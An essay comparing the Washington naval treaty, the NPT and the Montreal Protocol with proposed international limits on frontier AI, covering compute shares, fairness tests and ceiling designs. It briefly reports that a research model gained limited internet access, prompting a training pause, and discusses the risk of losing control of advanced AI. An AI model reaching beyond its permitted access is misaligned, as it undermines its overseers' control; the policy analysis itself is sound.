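After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships they could hardly afford. When they met in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building, scrap the ships under construction and fix the size of their battle fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. The final text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

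Japan's navy thought 60% of American strength was too little and wanted 70%. The historian Sadao Asada, writing in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), traces this demand to a rule of thumb that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50% larger than the defender's. The American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's at the 70% ratio, so an attack across the Pacific should fail, but 67% larger at 60%, so an attack might succeed. The Japanese delegation also argued that Japan already had 70%. It put the ratio of the existing British, American and Japanese fleets at 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

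Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, still accepted 60%. He was the navy minister and had designed Japan's building programme, but he had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with the United States. Asada writes that Kato expected a continued race to ruin Japan financially and regarded good relations with Washington as part of national defence. He thought a navy should be no larger than the country's industry could support.

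His reasoning applies to any state that is losing a race. Suppose the American fleet is 100 units and the Japanese fleet 70. If the United States adds another 100 and Japan can afford only 30, Japan ends up with 50% of American strength and a large debt. A treaty that holds Japan at 60% leaves it relatively stronger and richer. But if each country would have added only 20, Japan would have reached 75% without the treaty and should have refused it. A fixed ratio is attractive to a latecomer only if it expects the leader to pull further ahead, or if keeping up would cost more than the extra strength is worth.

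Scholars still disagree about whether the United States would have pulled ahead. Thirteen large American warships were under construction, and President Harding told a friendly journalist that the country would race if the other powers turned down his offer. But Bruce Berkowitz has argued that domestic politics would have limited battleship building even without a treaty. Maurer thinks this argument makes the outcome look too inevitable. In the same collection, Thomas Buckley points out that three American administrations did not build up to the limits they had negotiated, and he suspects that Hughes got a better ratio by negotiating than he would have got by building. If so, Japan may have conceded more than it needed to. But the administrations' restraint is weak evidence of what they would have done without a treaty, since the treaty removed much of the reason to build. Kato also had to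 decide while the American ships were still under construction.

In return, he got Article 19, which stopped the United States from adding fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines and Guam and put similar limits on Hong Kong and some of Japan's islands. An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore have had no strong base nearby. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes thought he was giving up little, because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for those bases anyway.

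Britain made a similar calculation. Although it had the largest fleet, it accepted equality with the United States because it expected to fall to third place in an open race. France wanted the same allowance as Japan, but it was rebuilding after the war and had no large building programme to give up. Maurer thinks the other three would probably have settled without France. A latecomer's allowance seems to have depended less on its needs than on what it could threaten to build.

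### Why Japan gave notice in 1934

Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. On the day Japan agreed to it, a witness saw the delegation's chief naval expert, Kato Kanji (no relation to the minister), in tears, shouting that war with America had begun. Kato had argued that the United States could turn its enormous industry to shipbuilding as soon as a war began. Japan could not, so it needed a larger navy in peacetime, and a limit on existing ships hurt it more. This is a good objection to any agreement that limits what states have and ignores how fast they could get more.

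Japanese newspapers were hostile too. The New Zealand Herald's *European Navies* (1921) quotes one that saw the agreement as part of a plan for Anglo-Saxon domination of Asia. Kato Tomosaburo denied that anyone had coerced him, but the Americans were pressing Japan. In the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes tells his ambassador to do his utmost to stop Japan from insisting on a different ratio.

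By the time Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, the naval staff, where Kato Kanji was second in command, had rewritten the national defence policy to name the United States as the main likely enemy. Because the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers and submarines, the navy also put more effort into them, and it planned to use large submarines to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific. A conference in London in 1930 extended the limits to these ships, but the Japanese prime minister had to overrule his naval staff to sign, and a nationalist shot him later that year.

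Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, in time to leave the treaty at its first expiry date two years later. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told Washington that Japan wanted to end the ratio system. Japan proposed replacing it with a common ceiling, a single limit up to which each navy could build. According to Papers Past's *Full Security*, Saito said that Japan would scrap half its navy if the United States and Britain accepted the same maximum.

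The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, replied that nations needed equal security, not equal armaments, because their defensive needs differed (Hull 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). His argument had merit, because the United States had two oceans to defend and Britain had an empire, so equal fleets would have made Japan by far the strongest power in its own waters. But his principle could justify almost any ratio if the strongest states defined everyone's needs.

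Japan had reasons besides the ranking for leaving the treaty. It had seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933, and a government with those ambitions might have withdrawn even if it had been allowed 70% of American tonnage. The naval race that followed went much as Kato Tomosaburo had feared. In 1940 Congress authorised an expansion of the American fleet by about 70%, which Japan could not match.

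### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its missing end date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other state that joins promises never to acquire any and accepts inspections. In return, all members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and all commit to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

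The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the treaty's record on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons impressive, since far fewer states have them than analysts feared in the 1960s. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today.

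Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up little that they wanted. A country with no bomb programme lost an option it was unlikely to use and gained some confidence that its neighbours would not build a bomb either. West Germany and Japan could have built one, but the United States had promised to defend them, which partly substituted for having their own. Many governments probably cared less about the treaty's ranking of nuclear and non-nuclear states than about restraining their neighbours.

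India had a serious nuclear programme but no powerful ally committed to its defence. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. In 1967 India's envoys asked the nuclear powers for security guarantees but got none that the government trusted. India refused to sign the treaty, objecting that it restrained states without nuclear weapons while placing no real limit on those that had them. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998.

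Because India refused to join the NPT, its access to nuclear fuel and equipment was restricted for decades. In 2008, exporting countries made an exception and allowed it to buy both without joining. Pakistan and Israel never joined either, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The NPT was originally due to last 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons lost the chance to make another extension conditional on disarmament. The promise to disarm has been partly kept, as the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through cuts by Washington and Moscow. But New START, the last agreement limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. Chatham House also points to China's accelerating build-up and France's announced expansion.

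The NPT review conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without an agreed outcome. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president saw no consensus and never put the text forward for adoption.

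The immediate cause of this was narrower than a revolt by the states without weapons. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the conferences of 2015 and 2022 also each deadlocked over a single regional issue. Both times, a recognised nuclear power blocked the text. In 2015 the United States would not accept a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying.

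Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the drafts. The United Nations lists references that were dropped or weakened, including those to a successor to New START, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep weapons indefinitely. Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and three other countries complained that they had shown far more flexibility than the nuclear powers.

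BASIC's *Broken Promises on Disarmament* argues that this imbalance erodes the treaty's authority more than any single crisis does. That may be right over the long run, but so far few members have left. Building a bomb is expensive and invites sanctions, and a state that seems to be trying may be bombed. Some members now stay at least partly because leaving is dangerous, so not all 191 parties are content with the ranking.

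### What separated acceptance from refusal

Unequal terms did not by themselves make latecomers refuse. Japan accepted a smaller fleet, and well over a hundred states accepted that five others could keep nuclear weapons. The latecomers that resisted were those that could manage without the treaty. China and India could make their own CFCs, India could build a bomb, and by 1934 Japan's leaders believed they could do better outside the naval limits. Near-universal membership is therefore a poor guide to whether a limit will hold, and the agreement of three or four latecomers that could manage without the treaty may matter more than that of the next hundred states.

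A latecomer's willingness to join a treaty seems to depend a good deal on what it expects to happen without one. Kato Tomosaburo expected Japan to lose the naval race. In 1968, many governments expected to have more nuclear-armed neighbours without the NPT. India in 1987 expected cheap refrigerators if it stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, and only a fund and a trade ban made joining more attractive.

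A good substitute makes a limit easier to accept, but only if latecomers can get it. India already knew how to make CFCs and objected to buying the replacements from Western companies. Those safer chemicals protected the ozone layer, but a substitute can also defeat the purpose of a limit. Replacing battleships with submarines mostly shifted the arms race to a different kind of vessel.

The evidence is mixed on whether unequal treaty terms need an end date. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich and poor countries end up at the same level, which is probably one reason poorer countries kept agreeing to new rounds. The Washington treaty's expiry date may have made the ratio easier to accept in 1922, but it also gave the treaty's opponents in the Japanese navy a date to work towards. The NPT has lasted more than fifty years with a ranking that has no end date, so an end date can hardly be essential.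 But the United States did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, partly because China's exemption had no end date.

This is not a tested theory. Even if only four conditions matter (a bad alternative, a usable substitute, compensation and an end date), and each is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and at most four appear here. The treaties also differ in many other ways. Montreal had a fund, but it also had cheap substitutes, a small industry and a trade ban, so we can't know whether India would have joined without the 1990 fund.

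The classification is loose as well. Japan counts as a success for fixed ratios in 1922 and as a failure in 1934. All four treaties were signed, so the comparison leaves out proposals that latecomers rejected at the start. In 1946, for example, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it would have given up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb three years later.

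## Who would halt first if the tests were applied to AI

Nobody seems to have published a ranking of AI producers based on the fairness tests for fossil fuels, so any such ranking has to be made by analogy. The United States would halt first under almost every version. The tests fit other producers much less well. Taiwan depends heavily on AI without leading in it, and India has almost no frontier AI to halt. A rule meant to protect people such as Iraqi teachers also gives odd results when applied to AI, because it would protect OpenAI's investors.

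### How far ahead the United States is

Chips are the easiest part of the lead to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The remaining 18% went to the rest of the world.

Chinese companies own even less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts their share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than the share of any one of the largest American cloud companies. Smuggling makes every Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by then. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Replacing it with the highest estimate would raise the Chinese total by only about half.

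China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

The best Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from the chip figures. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, found that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months and blames it on export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs).

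Other sources describe near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives about 3%. These numbers don't necessarily conflict with a lag of seven months, because a small percentage gain in a test score can take a long time. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index. That is only about 5% of the top scores, which are around 170, but it corresponds to four months of progress and is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

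The lag also depends on the skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, similarly rates Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, significantly below the newest frontier models.

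A seven-month lead is very short compared with the gaps in the fossil fuel schedules. Calverley and Anderson give Iraq 16 more years than the United States, but a latecomer to AI given even one extra year might overtake a leader that had stopped.

### Europe, the Gulf and India

The European Union has under 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG based partly on Epoch AI's data. Its best-known developer, the French company Mistral, released a model in May 2025 that scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as one Anthropic had released half a year earlier. Europe matters more as a supplier, because the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

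The Gulf states are trying to buy a place in the AI industry. The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States in 2025 to host a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the first users. It is hard to say whose computing power that is. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between activities on a country's territory and those of companies headquartered there, and warn that neither gives a government control by itself. Companies based in Switzerland, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is on Swiss soil. The Emirates could have the opposite problem, with many chips on their territory but a foreign company deciding what to train on them.

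India is further behind. In late 2025, the government's subsidised pool held about 38,000 AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so India's public pool would be less than 0.2% of that even if every chip were as fast as an H100. Private companies in India have more, but none has trained a model near the frontier.

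### Capacity, past benefit and cost

The United States would halt first under the capacity test, since it is very rich and has most of the chips. It would also halt first under the past-benefit test. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Caney's worry about blaming people for what earlier generations did in ignorance hardly applies to AI companies. The people who trained the leading models are mostly still running the companies, and several of them have warned publicly that the technology could be catastrophic.

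Responsibility is harder to measure for AI than for carbon, though. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet and has used up part of the carbon budget. A model that OpenAI trained in 2023 did not reduce anyone else's allowance, and most of its danger is gone if OpenAI has since retired it. Total past computing power would also be a poor measure of who created the risk. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, and that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24, roughly 120 times fewer. Kimi came out four months later and scored 145 on the index, against 147 for Grok. The Grok estimate is speculative, but it would have to be roughly 100 times too high for the two models to have used similar amounts.

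The test of lowest production cost does not clearly show who should halt first. On this evidence, Chinese developers get more ability out of each operation, so they could continue under this test. But their costs may be low partly because they follow the leaders. They can learn from published methods and from the outputs of better models, so their costs might rise if the leaders stopped.

None of the tests covers military power, which also matters to oil producers but is much more central to AI. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, writes in Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* that the United States and China each believe that falling behind would leave them vulnerable. A test based only on income and jobs would require the United States to stop first and leave out its main reason for refusing. On military power, the naval treaties are a better guide than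 the fossil fuel schedules.

### How much the American economy depends on AI

Dependence could complicate the American position, because AI accounts for a lot of recent growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Business investment grew at 12.7%, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. The economist Dean Baker attributes the growth in investment almost entirely to AI. His *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025.

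Much of this spending goes abroad, however. A data centre in Texas full of Taiwanese chips counts as American investment, but the imported chips are then subtracted from GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that the investment and related imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter. The effect was larger in the first quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending, including data centres and power, accounted for 0.73 percentage points of 2.1% growth, or about a third.

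Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom, which spending totals alone can't show. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) finds that data centre construction by itself has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, after accounting for the higher interest rates that result from the boom and hold back other investment such as housing. When the rise in share prices is included, the boom raises GDP by about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

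The United States depends on AI far less than Iraq depends on oil. Furman expects that losing both the data centre boom and the share gains would roughly reverse their effects, but faster. That could be painful and might well cause a recession if investors panicked, but the United States could still pay its teachers.

Furman's estimate excludes AI's effect on productivity, which he thinks is small so far. The United States would therefore give up mostly future income. Muttitt and Kartha gave Mozambique no extra time for gas revenue it had not yet received, and it would be strange to treat a much richer country more generously.

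### Taiwan and South Korea depend on AI without leading it

The economies that depend most on AI make its hardware. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026) reports that AI hardware has also made Taiwan a larger supplier of goods to the United States than mainland China.

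According to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, the trade insurer Allianz Trade values world exports of AI-related goods at $3.8 trillion in 2025 and attributes 12% of them to Taiwan. That is about $456 billion, or roughly 70% of Taiwan's total exports of some $640 billion. AI's true share is lower, because Allianz counts semiconductors and computing equipment in general, including chips that end up in phones and cars. Even so, Taiwan may depend on AI about as much as many oil exporters depend on oil. South Korea, which makes much of the world's computer memory, got about a quarter of its 2025 export earnings from semiconductors of all kinds, and that share has probably grown because chip prices have risen sharply.

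Both are rich, so on Muttitt and Kartha's tests they belong with Saudi Arabia and would get more time but no outside money. The extra time seems hard to provide, however. Iraq can keep its wells open after Canada closes its own, but Taiwan sells mainly to American companies, and TSMC would lose their orders as soon as they stopped buying chips. Giving Taiwan an extra five years would therefore mean letting its American customers continue for those five years.

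The size of the loss would depend on what stopped. Epoch AI's tentative estimates from May 2026 suggest that frontier developers did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power. If they stopped training larger models, most existing chips could still run existing models. That would help data centre owners more than Taiwan. TSMC earns its money when it makes chips, so its income depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows, and that growth could slow sharply even if existing chips stayed in use.

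### Where there is nothing to wind down

Most poor countries have no frontier AI training to halt. Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated computing power used in frontier training. AI has no equivalent of Iraq or Nigeria, poor countries that produce a great deal of oil and need years to replace the income.

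Iraq would therefore use more time to build other industries, whereas India or Kenya would need it to build frontier AI in the first place. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025) reports that at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted the benefits of AI to reach regions that lack computing power, talent, data or money.

The fossil fuel proposals offer little help to a country in this position. If Muttitt and Winkler's rule against new projects applied to AI, India could not start. Extra time for closing could benefit only the leaders, since only they have anything to close. Nearly all latecomers to AI resemble Namibia, which has discovered oil but not yet sold any, and these schedules treat such countries worst.

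Caney's argument from need gives latecomers a better claim, but as with energy, a country can often meet the need without producing anything itself. It may need a good AI tutor or medical adviser in its own language more than it needs to train the model. Need is at least as strong a reason for giving the country access to AI as for letting it produce AI, though the case for production is stronger if the country cannot trust the producers to keep selling.

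Extra time would also help little without chips. Even in China, smaller developers spend far less than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). An Indian company given ten extra years would probably still not reach the frontier if it couldn't buy hardware on that scale.

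The results for states are as follows.

| | Frontier AI to halt | Income | Dependence on AI | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Most of the world's | High | Fairly low | Stops first and helps pay for others |
| **China** | Some, about seven months behind | Middle | Probably fairly low | Stops soon afterwards |
| **European Union** | Little | High | Low | Stops early, but this changes little |
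| **Taiwan and South Korea** | Very little, but they supply the leaders | High | High | Deserve time that nobody can easily give them |
| **India** | Almost none | Low | Low | Has a claim to build or to get access |

### Differentiated responsibilities in writing about AI

Common but differentiated responsibilities, the climate principle behind most of these tests, rarely appears in work on AI, and when it does, it is used for a different purpose. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) cites the principle, through the Kyoto Protocol, as a major example of international law making allowance for development. The paper argues that poorer states can't fulfil every legal duty to the same extent as richer ones. Applied to AI, that might excuse a poor state from some of the work of protecting its citizens' rights, but it doesn't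 set a date for any state to halt.

Palacio borrows more from climate law. Her "AI Paris Agreement" would include common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, independent testing and mandatory incident reporting. She wants developing economies to have a voice alongside the countries at the frontier. But she does not propose different duties or dates for rich and poor states, although the Paris Agreement rests on that distinction.

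The gap may exist partly because few people who want to limit AI have thought of the limit as a loss to be shared fairly. They mostly want to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, and a dangerous system in Nairobi would be as bad as one in California. Climate negotiators can tolerate a few more years of emissions from Nigeria because each tonne does small, predictable harm. If a single AI system could do catastrophic harm, exempting any capable state would be much harder to justify.

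### Whether diversified firms should stop first

Companies train nearly all frontier models, so the tests could be applied to them directly. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Microsoft from software and cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all of theirs from AI. If dependent producers get more time, Google, Microsoft and Meta should stop before OpenAI and Anthropic.

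This has some merit, because Google could stop training frontier models tomorrow and remain one of the most profitable companies in the world, while Anthropic might not survive. It would also answer part of Vice President J.D. Vance's objection in Paris, reported by Uribe Terán, that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". But Vance opposed restrictions generally, so it probably would not have satisfied him.

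But the rule would let the most capable developers carry on. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 166, so the rule would stop the third-placed company while Anthropic and OpenAI continued. The result would be even stranger across borders, because Alibaba, which has many businesses besides AI, would have to stop before OpenAI.

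The diversified companies also supply computing power to the specialised ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. If Google stopped training its own models, it could rent the spare chips to Anthropic, and total frontier training might hardly fall.

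More fundamentally, the dependence test was meant for populations. Iraqis can't trade their stake in Iraq's economy for one in Norway's, but investors in OpenAI can also own shares in other companies, and its engineers can find other well-paid work. A rule that rewarded dependence would also be easy to exploit. Google could turn its AI division into a separate company, which would depend entirely on AI and qualify for a later date.

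So the rule does not fit firms, at least within one country. Fair sequencing is a response to the lack of a world government that could close every well and compensate the losers. The United States government, however, could require all its AI companies to stop on the same day and help workers who lost their jobs. If it wanted them to stop in sequence instead, the most capable developer should probably go first, whatever else it sells.

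### Firms that have halted or promised to halt alone

OpenAI has halted some of its work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

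These pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly without much damage, but they are weak evidence of whether it would stop for longer. OpenAI stopped to fix its own safety problems and restarted once it had fixed them. The September pause lasted eleven days, about a twentieth of the average American lead over China. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much smaller, if it has one at all.

In 2023 Anthropic made a more demanding promise, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, whatever other companies did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

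This resembles oil producers' argument that others will replace any barrels they stop producing. The argument is somewhat stronger for AI, because a rival can overtake a company that has stopped just by continuing as planned. But it works only if the company that keeps developing AI is more careful than its rivals, and every developer can believe that about itself.

Critics have not been persuaded. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. Over a thousand people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They can't all have wanted Anthropic to pause, and some may have objected mainly to the inconsistency.

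The revised policy still included a weaker promise. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is about as close as any AI company has come to a rule that the leading company should stop first, and it goes further than anything Canada or Norway has offered on oil. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions are met. Since November its newest model has had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, so under the February wording a delay would depend mainly on how dangerous Anthropic judges its own models to be.

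## What different AI limits do to the leaders' advantage

If Nigeria pumps oil for an extra year, Norway can make up for it by closing some of its own wells earlier, because the climate responds to total emissions. This kind of trade may not work for AI. Suppose developers are likely to lose control of any system above a certain level of ability. If American companies stop below that level and an Indian company passes it two years later, the American companies will probably have only delayed the disaster.

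People who worry about losing control of AI usually assume that the danger depends mainly on the most capable system anywhere. If they are right, a country that starts late can have more time to reach the capability ceiling, but it can't have a higher ceiling to make up for the late start. India, for example, could take ten years longer than the United States to reach the same limit.

Some other harms grow with total use, much as climate damage grows with total carbon emissions. Fraudsters don't need the best model to write convincing emails, and ten thousand of them do more damage than one. Job losses depend more on how many employers use AI than on how good the best system is. For these harms, less use in one place could offset more in another. Not all misuse adds up this way, though, since one model that helped someone build a biological weapon could be enough for a catastrophe.

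Even the risk of losing control may partly be the sum of the risks from each country's AI programme. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, gives each one's programme its own monthly chance of catastrophe, and counts both. Part of that chance comes from using a system of a given ability, and part from training a stronger one that nobody understands yet. A latecomer climbing to the ceiling therefore repeats some of the risk that the leader has already run, although it may benefit from safety research done in the meantime. But most of the danger comes at the highest levels of ability. At full speed in Gan's main scenario, a step of progress is nine times as dangerous at the end of the race as at the start.

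### Three designs compared

A common ceiling sets one level for everybody, and latecomers may still advance to it. A freeze in place holds each party at the level it has reached. A staggered halt makes leaders stop before latecomers, as the fossil fuel schedules do.

The invented figures below show how each design changes a lead. The leader starts at 100 points and the latecomer at 93. Both gain one point a month until a limit stops them, so the latecomer starts seven months behind, about the average gap between American and Chinese models. A minus sign means the latecomer is ahead.

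| Design | Lead at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 136 |
| Common ceiling at 112 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 112 |
| Freeze in place | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 100 |
| Staggered halt: leader stops now, latecomer in two years | 7 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 117 |
| The same, but the latecomer may not pass 100 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

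The leader stays seven points ahead under both the freeze and an open race. In the open race, though, the latecomer reaches today's frontier in seven months, whereas the freeze permanently keeps it from the capabilities the leader already has.

With the ceiling at 112, the leader keeps its whole lead for a year, then waits until the latecomer catches up in month 19. A higher ceiling helps the latecomer less. At 160, the leader could advance for five years before the limit affected it.

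Copying the fossil fuel schedules is the least safe of the four limits. The latecomer passes the leader after seven months and finishes at 117, above the common ceiling. No leader would sign this, and anyone worried about losing control of AI should not want one to. Forbidding the latecomer to pass 100 prevents the overtaking, but that is the same as a common ceiling at the leader's present level. So for AI, the fair sequence is mostly a common ceiling. The leader stops first because it reaches the ceiling first, and nobody has to negotiate separate dates.

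The illustration rests on two doubtful assumptions: that somebody can measure ability in points, and that the latecomer keeps its speed after the leader stops.

### What a training limit leaves alone

Two countries with equally good models can still differ greatly in how many copies they can run. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, so under the same ceiling it could run about seven times as many copies of a model of the same size. A limit on training would leave those chips running and might free more of them to serve paying customers.

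Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by moving computing power away from research on new capabilities. Companies would log what each of their chips was doing and publish the totals. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. At most 34% could have served customers before, so the company would have at least 50% more computing power to sell. If demand holds up, the slowdown could increase its revenue, which it could spend on more chips.

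The leaders would also keep the data they have bought or generated and their engineers, who know which expensive experiments failed. Their existing models can write code and produce training data for the next ones. The leaders could use all of this as soon as a temporary limit ended.

Some of these advantages would shrink under a common ceiling. Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic partly because their models are better, and if a dozen companies reached the ceiling, some of them would probably sell the same thing for less. Under a freeze in place, the leaders could keep charging extra for better models.

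A freeze would also have to deal with models that nobody outside a company has seen. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes figures that Anthropic published on 4 December. Its best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Anthropic's public models improved by 9.5 points between June and November, so the gap is about three or four months of progress at that pace. Latecomers may have unreleased models too, but a government that agreed to a freeze based on public models would not know how large a gap it was accepting.

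Another problem is that if governments announce a freeze for next January, every developer has a reason to train the largest model it can by December. The Montreal Protocol's late reference period for developing countries created a weaker form of the same incentive.

### How better methods weaken a compute ceiling

Nobody can hold a treaty partner to a score such as "112 points", so most proposals limit training compute instead. That limit has to keep falling to offset improvements in training methods, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls algorithmic progress.

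Estimates of the speed vary widely. An earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed to reach a given level in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text, fell about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the training that follows pretraining, and estimates that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt. MIRI's estimate is for catching up with abilities that other models already had, which may be much easier than reaching them first.

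Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling of 10^26 operations, and two years later the regulator wants to hold ability at the same level. If methods improve threefold a year, the regulator has to divide the ceiling by 9, to about 10^25. If they improve 16-fold a year, it has to divide the ceiling by 256, to about 4 × 10^23. A ceiling that low would restrict many small developers, including universities, and inspectors would have far more places to check.

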